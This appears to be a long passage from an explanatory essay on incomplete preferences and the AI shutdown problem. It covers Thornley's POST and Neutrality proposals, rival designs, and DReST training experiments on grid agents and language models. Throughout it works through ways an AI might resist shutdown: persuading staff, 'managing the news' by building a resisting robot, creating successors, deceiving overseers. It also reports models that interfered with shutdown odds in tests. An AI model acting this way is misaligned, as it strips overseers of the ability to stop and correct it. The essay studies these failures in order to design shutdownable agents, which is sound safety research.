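A comparison of *gains* across the two states is more useful. The policy of always betting is worth exactly 1 because a gain in one belief state counts as much as a gain in the other, so the committee's disagreements cancel out. If gains after "urn Y" counted four times as much as gains after "urn X", the policy would be worth anything from −0.5 to 5.5, and the agent would have a gap between always betting and never betting. This relative weight plays the same role that k, the exchange rate between gains, played when the assistant had to load a program. As in that case, the constant m, which determines how a compares with c, makes no difference.

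Supplying k doesn't remove every gap, however. Let k be 1 and suppose the assistant's probability p for message E runs from 0.3 to 0.6. The writing program, which gives it the plan "a, d", is better than the experiment's program, which gives it "b, c", by

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which runs from −0.4 to 0.2. The assistant still doesn't know which program to load, and a ranking of a against c wouldn't help. It needs better evidence about the message or a rule for choosing without it.

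### Possibilities the agent hasn't considered

Better evidence won't always make an agent's attitudes precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Bradley's 2009 paper *Revising Incomplete Attitudes* lists several reasons for imprecision. The agent may be unaware of a prospect, have limited powers of reasoning, be ignorant of relevant facts, or have conflicting evidence or values. Evidence can supply missing facts, and more thought may help an agent that hasn't finished reasoning, but neither will necessarily settle a conflict of values.

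DiGiovanni's much broader argument from unawareness concerns impartial altruists, who care about everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live. To prefer one action to another on those grounds, they need some reason to expect its total consequences to be better. But they can describe many of those consequences only coarsely, and others have never occurred to them. DiGiovanni concludes that their estimates should be so imprecise that impartial altruism gives them no reason to prefer any action to any other. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide them.

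If that is right, an impartial altruist who follows Bewley's rule has a preferential gap between almost any two actions. But unknown effects that two actions share cancel out under the rule, so the argument requires that the unknown effects differ between the actions and that we can't tell which action they favour. That is plausible for two different careers, but much less obvious for two nearly identical donations.

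One objection is that unknown good and bad effects cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which way the effects point is different from knowing that they balance exactly. Another objection is that people choose sensibly in everyday life despite being unaware of many things. The reply is that everyday choices involve mechanisms people understand well or methods that have worked in similar cases, and that effects on the distant future involve neither. The distinction is fair, but it makes the conclusion depend on how poorly we understand the future, which is a matter of degree.

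The degree of imprecision also affects whether learning can help. If a hypothesis can have any probability from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence leaves that range unchanged, because updating doesn't move a probability of 0 or 1. But if the range is 0.01 to 0.99, and the agent makes ten independent observations that are each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the lower end rises to about 0.91.

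Some critics reject imprecise probabilities. Grilo (2026), in a post also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, agrees with Elga and so is not worried by the unawareness argument. That response is only as strong as the argument from the two bets, which an agent can answer by making a plan.

*A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* raises a different problem. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons and has two hypotheses, to which it can't assign probabilities. On one hypothesis, only the left button brings success, and on the other, only the right button does. Nothing else distinguishes the buttons, so the agent should press each with probability 0.5, which gives it a 50% chance of success on either hypothesis. A further assumption in the post is that a rational agent is stable, meaning that it won't hand its choice over to an agent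 that behaves differently.

Stability prevents the agent from handing over to one that presses the left button with probability 0.75. It must therefore choose a 50% chance of success on both hypotheses over a 75% chance on the left-button hypothesis and 25% on the other. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets to press a button. If the coin lands tails, it succeeds for certain on the left-button hypothesis and fails for certain on the other. Keeping the choice now gives the agent chances of 75% and 25%, while handing over to an agent that always presses the right button gives 50% on both. Stability requires it to keep the choice, so it must now choose 75% and 25% over 50% on both, the opposite of its earlier choice.

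Under maximality, the agent may pick either pair of chances, because each is better on one hypothesis and worse on the other. The contradiction arises because stability requires the agent to keep the choice. A weaker principle that only permitted the agent to go on behaving as it does would not lead to a contradiction.

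## Could missing preferences keep an AI from resisting shutdown?

If the laboratory assistant prefers its last-evening write-up (a) to its week-long experiment (c), or the reverse, it has a reason to influence whether the staff send message E, which announces that they will switch it off tonight. Its designers might therefore want it to have a preference gap between the two. Some leading language models already resist shutdown in some tests, and evaluations such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) check for this behaviour.

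Nate Soares and colleagues described the shutdown problem in 2015. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) states it as the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, never resists shutdown because it doesn't represent the possibility of being shut down. But an agent with a model of its situation may infer that most goals are easier to achieve while it is running. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of fetching coffee, which an agent can't do if it's "dead".

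### Prevent, leave or cause

Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These options change only the probability of a press, not what the agent can achieve afterwards. For the assistant, message E plays the role of the press. Suppose the probability of E is 0.5 if the assistant leaves the staff alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent the message, and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. If a is worth 1 and c is worth 3, leaving the staff alone has an expected value of 2, trying to prevent the message 2.8, and trying to cause it 1.2.

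An agent needn't maximise expected utility to behave like this. Thornley's theorem relies on six weaker conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its weak preferences are transitive.
- It likes a gamble at least as much when the better result becomes more likely.
- It is indifferent between gambles that differ only in how they divide probability among results it likes equally.
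- It predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.
- Other things equal, it doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

An agent that meets these conditions will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if its preference is reversed. Thornley's other two theorems suggest that useful agents will often have such preferences. An agent that distinguishes finely enough between outcomes to be useful will tend to prefer either a press or no press. An agent patient enough to be useful will give up something now to influence a later press, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

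Completeness makes the dangerous preferences almost unavoidable, though it isn't among the six conditions. Thornley's essay *The Shutdown Problem*, which shares its main title with the article, gives a short proof. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that earns $2 to an equally long run that earns $1, and compares both with a shorter run. If the agent is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short one. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run. Completeness rules out gaps, so the agent must have a preference in at least one of the two comparisons. If we add long runs that earn $3, $4 and so on, the agent can still be indifferent between the short run and at most one of the long runs.

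The same reasoning applies to the assistant. None of the thirteen complete rankings of a, b, c and d contains more than two ties, so the assistant always has a strict preference in at least two of the four cross-belief pairs. If it expects to do a after E and c otherwise, it has a reason to influence the message unless a and c are exactly tied, which requires k + m = 1. From that tie, a slightly better experiment would give it a reason to prevent E, and a slightly better write-up would give it a reason to cause E. Its designers would have to maintain the exact tie however its abilities changed, whereas a preference gap can survive slight improvements like these.

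### Different lengths and incompatible beliefs

A trajectory is a whole course of the agent's operation, ending at shutdown, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length and none between any two of different lengths. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

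The assistant's options a and b belong to trajectories that end tonight, while c and d belong to trajectories that last all week. The four pairs of options that span both belief states are therefore the same four pairs whose trajectories differ in length, so an assistant with only its two local rankings satisfies POST.

The two kinds of pair coincide only because the messages are about shutdown. If the messages instead reported which of two instruments was working, the assistant would still have options in incompatible belief states, but its trajectories could all have the same length. In that case, POST wouldn't require any gaps in its preferences. Conversely, an agent that can either switch itself off now or carry on working chooses between trajectories of different lengths from a single belief state.

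While the assistant only waits for the message, no decision can contain both a and c, which was the reason for not requiring it to compare them. Once it can influence the message, each of its options carries some chance of a and some chance of c, so it faces both lengths in one decision.

Thornley argues that competent agents give every trajectory length some probability. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never raise that probability, whatever it observed, and might accept a bet in which it would lose everything if that length came about and gain nothing otherwise. On this view, even after E the assistant shouldn't be completely certain that it will be off by tomorrow, so its two belief states would never be strictly incompatible. Thornley's training method also offers agents direct choices between trajectories of different lengths. We therefore can't justify POST by claiming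 that an agent never has to choose between such trajectories. The justification has to be that designers benefit when the agent lacks a preference between them.

### From POST to Neutrality

A gap between a and c isn't enough to make the assistant leave the staff alone. If it compares options by unanimity among utility functions and m can be any number, it also has a gap between leaving the staff alone and paying to interfere, so it may do either. Thornley needs further conditions to rule out interference.

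The argument first extends POST from trajectories to lotteries. Two lotteries count as same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same lengths, even if the probabilities differ. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no length in common, then under POST the agent doesn't prefer any result of one to any result of the other. Negative Dominance, one of the two principles in Lederman's puzzle, then rules out a preference between the lotteries themselves.

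Lotteries that share only some trajectory lengths need a separate argument. In this table, the three states are equally likely, and each entry gives the agent's earnings and trajectory length.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
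| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Gamble A is better than B in the first two states, and the agent has a gap between them in the third. Each gamble in the table is likewise better than the next in two states and differs from it in length in the remaining state, and F is better than A in the same way. An agent that preferred A to B because A is better in two states would therefore have to prefer B to C, and so on around a cycle. Thornley concludes that an agent that avoids cycles and isn't arbitrary about which pairs it ranks will have no preference between lotteries that share only some of their lengths.

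The next condition concerns paying to change the odds. Suppose a shop gives a customer a free ice cream and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. The customer has no preference between any two flavours on the wheel. For a dollar, the server will make one flavour more likely. Thornley thinks a competent customer would refuse, whether they are indifferent between the flavours or have a gap in their preferences. A customer who would happily spin the wheel even when they could choose a flavour has no reason to pay to influence it.

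The condition, applied to trajectories, implies that an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley calls this Neutrality. More exactly, the agent chooses lottery X over a same-length lottery Y if X is at least as good as Y given each length and better given at least one.

The ice cream condition is the most important one here because it turns a missing preference into a firm refusal. Thornley expects ordinary training to instil it. An agent that fetches coffee and has no preference between two identical cups would waste its user's money by bribing the barista to hand over the one on the right, so training will discourage the bribe. However, the coffee agent's user doesn't care which cup arrives either, while a laboratory may care a great deal whether its assistant runs for an evening or a week. Designers would be relying on the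 agent to apply the same habit where it lacks a preference but its users have one.

### A case with two lengths

Suppose the staff will probably switch the assistant off tonight. It can leave them alone or spend part of the evening persuading them to wait. Persuading them leaves it with 2 fewer units of value, however long it runs.

| | Leave them alone | Persuade them |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of shutdown tonight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
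| Value if it is off tonight | 10 | 8 |
| Value if it runs all week | 30 | 28 |
| Expected utility | 12 | 26 |
| Sum of the two values | 40 | 36 |

An expected utility maximiser would persuade them, because the long week is worth more and persuasion makes it much more likely. An assistant that satisfies Neutrality leaves them alone, because that is better by 2 whichever length the week is. Thornley thinks resisting shutdown nearly always makes an agent do worse at each length, since the time and computing power it uses to resist can't also go toward its goals.

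Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which each option is better at a different length. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Earning the dollar is better if the agent shuts down early, and investing is better if it doesn't. Neutrality+ covers these cases. For lotteries X and Y that give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths I, the agent chooses X over Y if

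Σ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σ uᵢ(Yᵢ), summing over every length i in I.

Here Xᵢ is lottery X given that the trajectory has length i, and uᵢ is the agent's utility function for that length. In the investment example, earning the dollar now gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The formula leaves out the probability of each length but includes the probabilities of results within a length.

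The sum makes sense only if the utility functions share a scale. Thornley fixes the scale with a test inspired by Frank Ramsey. For the assistant, the test is

u₁(a) − u₁(b) = u₂(c) − u₂(d) if and only if the assistant is indifferent between ½a + ½d and ½b + ½c.

Designers can choose the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between a particular pair of such lotteries. They also have to train it to prefer a slightly improved version of either lottery to the other, since otherwise its lack of preference might be a preferential gap rather than indifference.

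The investment example shows how the proof of Neutrality+ works. Investing can be written as (0, 3) and earning the dollar now as (1, 1), where the first number is the value given early shutdown. Neutrality implies that the agent prefers investing to an even chance of the two results in (0, 2.5). Ramsey's test implies that it is indifferent between (0, 2.5) and (1.2, 1.3), which moves 1.2 units from the long trajectory to the short one. The agent prefers (1.2, 1.3) to (1, 1) by Neutrality, because it is better at both lengths. It therefore prefers investing to earning the dollar now, by transitivity. With more than two lengths, the proof also needs a weak independence condition so that the agent can make such exchanges inside a larger lottery.

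### Neutrality+ uses k but not m

Ramsey's test is the assistant's choice between its two programs, "a, d" and "b, c", when E has probability 0.5. The training therefore supplies k, the exchange rate between gains in the two situations. It doesn't supply m, which sets how a compares with c, but the assistant doesn't need m to choose a program, because adding the same number to every value of the long week adds that number to both sides of the inequality. The assistant can choose which program to load without having a preference between a and c, and it gains nothing by changing the probability of E.

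Because the probabilities of the lengths don't affect the agent's choice, designers can also use k to make the agent act on a fixed estimate of them. To make the assistant act as if the long week were four times as likely as shutdown tonight, they can count gains in the long week four times as much. The drawback is that the assistant keeps this weight whatever it learns. Suppose a reliable colleague says that E is 99% likely, and that running the experiment would improve the long week exactly as much as writing up would improve the last evening. An expected utility maximiser would load the writing program, but an assistant that follows Neutrality+ would load the experiment's program, because it would still count the gain in the long week four times as much.

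Even if E arrived, this weight wouldn't change unless E made the assistant completely certain, and Thornley argues that a competent agent is never completely certain. Designers could set different weights for trajectories that begin with a shutdown warning, but they would have to anticipate the kinds of warning the agent might receive.

Thornley compares agents that follow Neutrality+ to expected utility maximisers who are certain that they can't affect when they shut down. Agents that act this way can be reckless, even if their actual beliefs about shutdown are accurate. In one example, an agent can work honestly for $1 or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of continuing if it works and a 1% chance if it steals, so working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3. The agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or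 not it is shut down.

Thornley replies that people can at least shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That is a good reply if the agent's first mistakes are small, but less reassuring if the agent could do something irreversible before anyone stops it.

### Settling on an outcome and defending it

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth describes a shutdownable agent as one that pursues one goal until someone presses the button and another goal afterwards. Wentworth worries that an agent with incomplete preferences may settle on one outcome at the start and then defend it. Petersen's limits on trammelling don't remove this worry, because they allow an agent to commit to one of several acceptable plans. An assistant that settled on the long week might then protect it as if it had preferred it all along.

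Neutrality+ prevents the simplest version of this problem. The assistant never has to settle on a length, because every option leaves both lengths possible. At each step, defending the long week would involve some loss and would not increase the sum.

An agent could still resist shutdown in a subtler way, by arranging in advance to be shut down in some circumstances and to keep running in others. Thornley calls this managing the news. Suppose an agent will earn $2 whatever happens. If a coin lands heads, the agent will keep running but earn nothing more. If the coin lands tails, the agent will probably shut down early, but it will earn another $3 if it keeps running. Before the toss, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails.

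| Result | Probability without robot | Probability with robot |
|---|---|---|
| Long run, $2 (heads) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short run, $2 (tails) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Long run, $5 (tails) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The agent earns $2 in a short run with or without the robot. In a long run, it earns an average of (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50 without the robot and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 = $3.33 with it. An agent that follows Neutrality+ therefore builds the robot if it costs nothing. If the robot costs $1, the short-run and long-run amounts add up to 1 + 2.33 = $3.33 with the robot and 2 + 2.50 = $4.50 without it, so the agent doesn't build it.

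The problem arises only if the agent can bind itself before the toss, since after the toss it won't spend resources to resist. Thornley expects the resources required to deter the agent from most such commitments, and expects it to make the rest in the way that takes the fewest resources, which is likely to be easy to notice. That seems more plausible if the agent has to build a robot than if it can schedule a short computer program, which may take almost no effort.

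Managing the news also makes these agents violate Independence. Lederman's puzzle forces a choice between Independence and Negative Dominance, and Thornley's agents keep Negative Dominance. They are therefore vulnerable to money pumps that exploit violations of Independence, which might lead them to change their own preferences. Thornley replies that changing them would be difficult and use a lot of resources, and that the way that uses the fewest would probably be easy to notice.

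### Successors and side effects

The robot is an example of a successor agent, a new agent that the original creates to work on its behalf. Thornley expects most successors to be copies, because copying is the easiest way to make a capable agent, and a perfect copy would also be neutral. To make a capable successor that resists shutdown, the agent would have to change the copy's parameters without damaging its abilities, so it would face its own alignment problem. The agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide the attempt. These replies are weaker if the agent can hire an existing AI system that nobody trained to satisfy POST.

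Agents can also block their own shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Having several independent ways to shut the agent down makes it unlikely to block them all by chance.

A commenter on the forum version of *The shutdown problem* argues that avoiding shutdown may often be a side effect of deceiving people. Deception may help the agent however long it runs before shutdown, so Neutrality wouldn't discourage it. Extra shutdown buttons don't help much, because people who have been fooled have no reason to press any of them. The commenter also doubts that agents will behave sensibly when they have to suppose, for example, that people saw them do something outrageous and didn't shut them down.

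Thornley discusses a related case. Suppose leaving the button alone is worth 1 given early shutdown and 3 given a longer run. Resisting is worth 0 given early shutdown and 10 given a longer run, because an agent that resisted and survived would take that as evidence of its own power. Leaving the button alone totals 4 and resisting totals 10, so the agent resists.

Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. If a feeble attempt is worth 11 given a longer run, the agent prefers it to a serious one, even though the feeble attempt raises the chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001. Surviving without resisting would also be good news, since it would suggest to the agent that people approve of what it is doing. These are reasonable guesses about what an agent would infer from surviving, but Neutrality+ doesn't guarantee that they are right.

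### Preferences that depend on a request

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad doubts that shutdown is as hard as Thornley's theorems suggest. A dog may prefer eating something foul to dropping it, but prefer dropping it once its owner has asked. Similarly, an agent may normally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop if someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing would have bad results. It also makes resistance an act of disobedience, which matters to an agent that cares about human preferences.

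An agent may have one ranking of its options for when people ask it to stop and another for when they don't. These rankings don't determine whether it would try to prevent the request. An agent that treats requests as good evidence has a reason to let people make them, because evidence helps it choose better when gathering it has no downside. An agent that merely dislikes disobeying could avoid disobedience by making sure nobody asks it to stop. To prevent this, its respect for human preferences would have to include letting people form and express them freely.

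Thorstad also argues that POST costs too much in performance. The example is a small grid game in which an agent collects coins and can extend the game from two moves to five by pressing a button. Ordinary training teaches agents to press the button and collect more coins. Training for POST teaches them to vary the length, so they sometimes give up the coins that a longer game would bring, and the loss has no limit if those coins can be arbitrarily valuable. (Such training does make agents less likely to pay to influence when they shut down, according to *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*.)

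Thorstad compares these agents to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off having kept the money. This ignores that refusing to pay makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks a driver for $10 to protect a parked car. The driver would rather not have paid whether or not the windshield ends up smashed, but paying makes damage much less likely. Thornley answers that the driver should pay because they prefer paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one, whereas a POST agent has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths.

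The agent is therefore not making a mistake by its own standards, but its users still lose out. The laboratory can limit that loss by having staff decide when a longer run is worthwhile. Whether the remaining loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without POST.

### Two designs without POST

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon propose a different solution in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They describe each option as a task paired with a response to a shutdown instruction. If the agent's preferences about tasks don't depend on its response, and vice versa, an option's utility is the value of the response plus the value of the task.

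The agent could receive a fixed bonus for obeying the instruction, but enough work would outweigh any finite bonus. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, the agent does better by disobeying if that lets it complete more than ten extra tasks. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option infinitely valuable, so the agent couldn't tell which task was better. Benavoli and colleagues instead give obedience lexical priority, so the agent compares options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. It then never blocks an instruction for the sake of any number of tasks, and it can still choose the best task among its obedient options.

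This ranking violates continuity but not completeness, so the solution doesn't depend on missing preferences. The ranking also compares options only after the agent has an instruction. Suppose the assistant obeys whichever message it receives, and we extend its ranking to compare receiving one message with receiving the other. It obeys equally in both cases, so the ranking depends on the value of the tasks. If the experiment is worth more than the write-up, the assistant has a reason to make the staff send the message that lets it run all week.

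Strict priority also causes trouble when results are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a strict rule against killing might prevent an AI from driving, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because it is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. But if any increase in the chance of obeying outweighs any amount of useful work, the agent might spend all its time checking that it can receive instructions.

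Wentworth and Lorell's *A shutdown problem proposal* divides the agent into two parts. The first pursues the agent's ordinary goal and assumes that nobody will press the shutdown button. The second pursues a shutdown goal and assumes that someone will. The agent acts only when both parts agree, and otherwise takes a default action. The first part has no reason to disable a button that it assumes nobody will press, and the second vetoes successors that would ignore the button.

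Each part treats the button's state as if someone had set it from outside, so it doesn't take that state as evidence of anything else. This avoids the problem with the coin and the robot. If the agent assumes a long run in this way, it still considers heads and tails equally likely, and it expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = $3.50 with or without the robot.

However, one commenter points out that an agent that treats the button as independent of people's decisions to press it will lose money to anyone who knows that the two are linked. A proposed remedy is to add a third part that bets using accurate beliefs, but it isn't clear whether that part would try to influence the button.

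The vetoes cause other problems. If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown part may be content to veto everything. It may also veto long-term investments because it assumes the agent will shut down before they pay off. The reply in the discussion is that the shutdown part has different goals, so it needn't count an investment's early cost as a loss. Each part could also threaten to veto everything unless it gets more of what it wants.

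If the two parts do reach an agreement, Wentworth and Lorell's argument about John and David's pizza suggests that the agent will maximise a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. The weights would mostly reflect bargaining power, not the probability that someone presses the button. They play much the same role as k in Neutrality+, though there the designers choose k directly. The agent still has no use for m, because neither part thinks it can change whether anyone presses the button.

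## Can such preferences be trained into AI systems and measured?

Designers who want an agent to satisfy POST have to train it not to prefer one length to another. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, tends to instill such preferences. If the laboratory assistant gets more reward from a long week than from a last evening, it will learn to secure the week.

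### A reward that falls with repetition

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a reward that falls when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. They call it DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays the same short game many times in a row, with no memory of earlier rounds. If it collects coins worth c in round i, it receives

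λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. The number m is the most the agent could have collected at that length, so the best short run and the best long run earn the same reward before the discount. An agent that spread its choices evenly would have chosen each length about (i − 1)/k times before round i. The exponent is therefore positive for a length the agent has overused, which lowers the reward, and negative for a length it has underused, which raises the reward.

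Suppose the assistant plays two rounds with λ = 0.9 and chooses an evening or a week in each. The discount factor is 1 in the first round. In the second, it is 0.9^0.5 = 0.949 if the assistant repeats its first choice and 0.9^−0.5 = 1.054 if it switches. An assistant that does its best job both times earns 1.949 in total by repeating and 2.054 by switching.

It can't switch reliably, because it doesn't remember the first round. It has to choose the week with the same probability p in both rounds, so it switches with probability 2p(1 − p) and expects to earn

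1.949 + 0.105 × 2p(1 − p).

This comes to 1.95 if it always chooses the week, 1.97 if p is 0.9, and 2.00 if p is 0.5. Doing a worse job never helps. If tidying the data earns 40% as much as the write-up, an assistant that tidies loses 60% of that round's reward and gains nothing in the other round. The best policy is therefore to choose the length as if by tossing a fair coin, then do the best job available at that length. Thornley and colleagues prove that this holds for any series of more than one round. The penalty for repetition also grows quickly, so an agent that has chosen one length 63 times in a row earns less than 4% of the full reward for choosing it again.

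### Coins and a delay button

Thornley and colleagues tested the method on simple agents that move around a small grid collecting coins. In their main example, the game ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in the short game and 3 in the long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins, for 131,072 rounds each.

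They scored the agents on two measures. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (expected coins at length l)/(most coins possible at length l).

Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l).

With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses each equally often and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same one. A 90–10 split scores 0.47.

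The DReST agents scored 0.90 on usefulness and 0.99 on neutrality, while the ordinary agents scored 0.94 and 0.20. Both groups learned to collect coins about equally fast. Thorstad's objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* still applies, because this measure of usefulness ignores the coins an agent gives up by choosing the short game. An agent that chooses the short and long games equally often collects 2.5 coins on average, while one that always presses the button to get the long game collects 3.

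Outside a grid, designers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve at each length. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran a version without dividing by m, with a coin worth 1 at one length and a coin worth anything from 0.01 to 100 at the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. An agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues think even a lopsided split is enough, because an agent that chooses at random, even with uneven odds, has no reason to give anything up to shift those odds further.

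### New grids and language models

Each of those agents learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 others with new designs.

| Agent | Usefulness, training grids | Usefulness, new grids | Neutrality, new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
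| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents did better than the ordinary ones on new grids, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids. Training on a wider variety of grids also helped. In a shorter run with only 34 training grids, the PPO agents' neutrality on new grids was 0.52, compared with 0.81 when they trained on all 976.

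Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of such grids. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best long option 436 times, the best short option 564 times, and never a worse one. They then tested whether models would influence a human overseer to make a longer run more likely, even though this meant fewer coins whichever length resulted. A model trained with an ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, and the DReST model 47% of the time. The difference is large, but a model that had merely learned to choose at random between any two options would also do so about half the time.

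The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* contains a better test. It uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and everyday tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each training prompt offers a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. The test prompts instead let the model give something up to change the odds of an early shutdown, in one case while it is drafting a mayor's speech.

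| | Leave the odds alone | Change the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early shutdown | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Score if shut down early | 4 | 3 |
| Score if shut down late | 9 | 8 |
| Expected score | 6.0 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score changes the odds, and one that satisfies Neutrality leaves them alone.

| Model | Neutrality score | Average probability of changing the odds | Prompts where changing them is the likelier choice |
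|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.009 | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.998 | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.709 | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.999 | 0.227 | 0.0% |

These results are harder to explain as coin-tossing, because both models ended up well below 0.5 and Llama started below it. They are some evidence for Thornley's prediction that agents trained to satisfy POST will also refuse to pay to change the time of their shutdown, since the training prompts never involved such payments.

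The refusal is far from complete, though. If a model had an independent 0.23 chance of interfering at each opportunity, it would have about a 93% chance of interfering at least once in ten opportunities. A model that always took its more probable option would almost never interfere, so the rate of interference depends heavily on how its operators turn probabilities into actions.

The control prompts also cast doubt on whether Llama is neutral about length. When changing the odds improved the score at both lengths, a neutral agent should have changed them. Qwen tended to, but Llama often didn't. Llama may have learned to avoid options that affect shutdown rather than to lack a preference about length. That behavior might be desirable in a laboratory, but the theory behind POST gives no reason to expect it to last.

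### What random choice can mean

An agent lacks a preference between two options, on Thornley's behavioural definition, if it chooses between them at random. Thornley and colleagues argue that if someone picks X over Y 60% of the time, we naturally conclude that they have no preference. On the other common definition, an agent lacks a preference if it keeps whatever it already has, as John and David do when one of them vetoes a trade. Cullen and colleagues reject that definition partly because some choices have no status quo.

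Neither definition separates a preferential gap from indifference. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) notes that it isn't obvious how to tell the two apart from people's choices. People also randomise to hedge. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) describes an experiment designed to identify choices that broad classes of complete preferences could explain. Many of the subjects' choices fell outside those classes. The paper attributes deliberate randomising to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

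In the two-round DReST example, the assistant tosses a coin because that maximises its expected reward over both rounds. An agent with complete preferences about total reward would do the same, so random choice during training doesn't show that an agent has a gap in its preferences.

Thornley and colleagues argue for a gap by comparing three trajectories. In one grid, DReST agents reliably choose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, and choose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another grid, they choose at random between that short run and the worse long run. These random choices can't both express indifference, because by transitivity the agents would then be indifferent between the two long runs.

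The argument is valid for a single agent, but Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each grid. One agent might be indifferent in the first grid and another in the second. The researchers planned to repeat the test with one agent across several grids.

A sweetening test on a single agent would go further. Suppose a trained assistant picks the write-up (a) over the experiment (c) about half the time, and let a⁺ be the write-up with a small bonus. The tester offers the assistant a choice between a⁺ and c, and between a⁺ and a, many times each, in a fresh session each time and with the order of the options varied.

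| Explanation of the even split | a⁺ against c | a⁺ against a |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | a⁺ nearly always | a⁺ nearly always |
| Noisy choice between near-equals | a⁺ more often, rising with the bonus | a⁺ more often, rising with the bonus |
| Preferential gap | still about even | a⁺ nearly always |
| Habit of randomising between lengths | still about even | a⁺ nearly always |

Noise can look like a gap if the assistant finds it easy to compare two write-ups but hard to compare a write-up with an experiment. The tester should therefore repeat the test with larger bonuses. If noise caused the split, the assistant would choose the option with the bonus more and more often as the bonus grew. An assistant that satisfied POST would keep splitting its choices however large the bonus became.

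The test can't distinguish a preferential gap from a habit of randomising, and on Thornley's behavioural definition the two are the same. Any difference matters only if they lead to different behaviour elsewhere, for example when the assistant can give something up to influence the message. Designers would therefore learn more from testing whether it does so than from repeatedly seeing it choose each option equally often.

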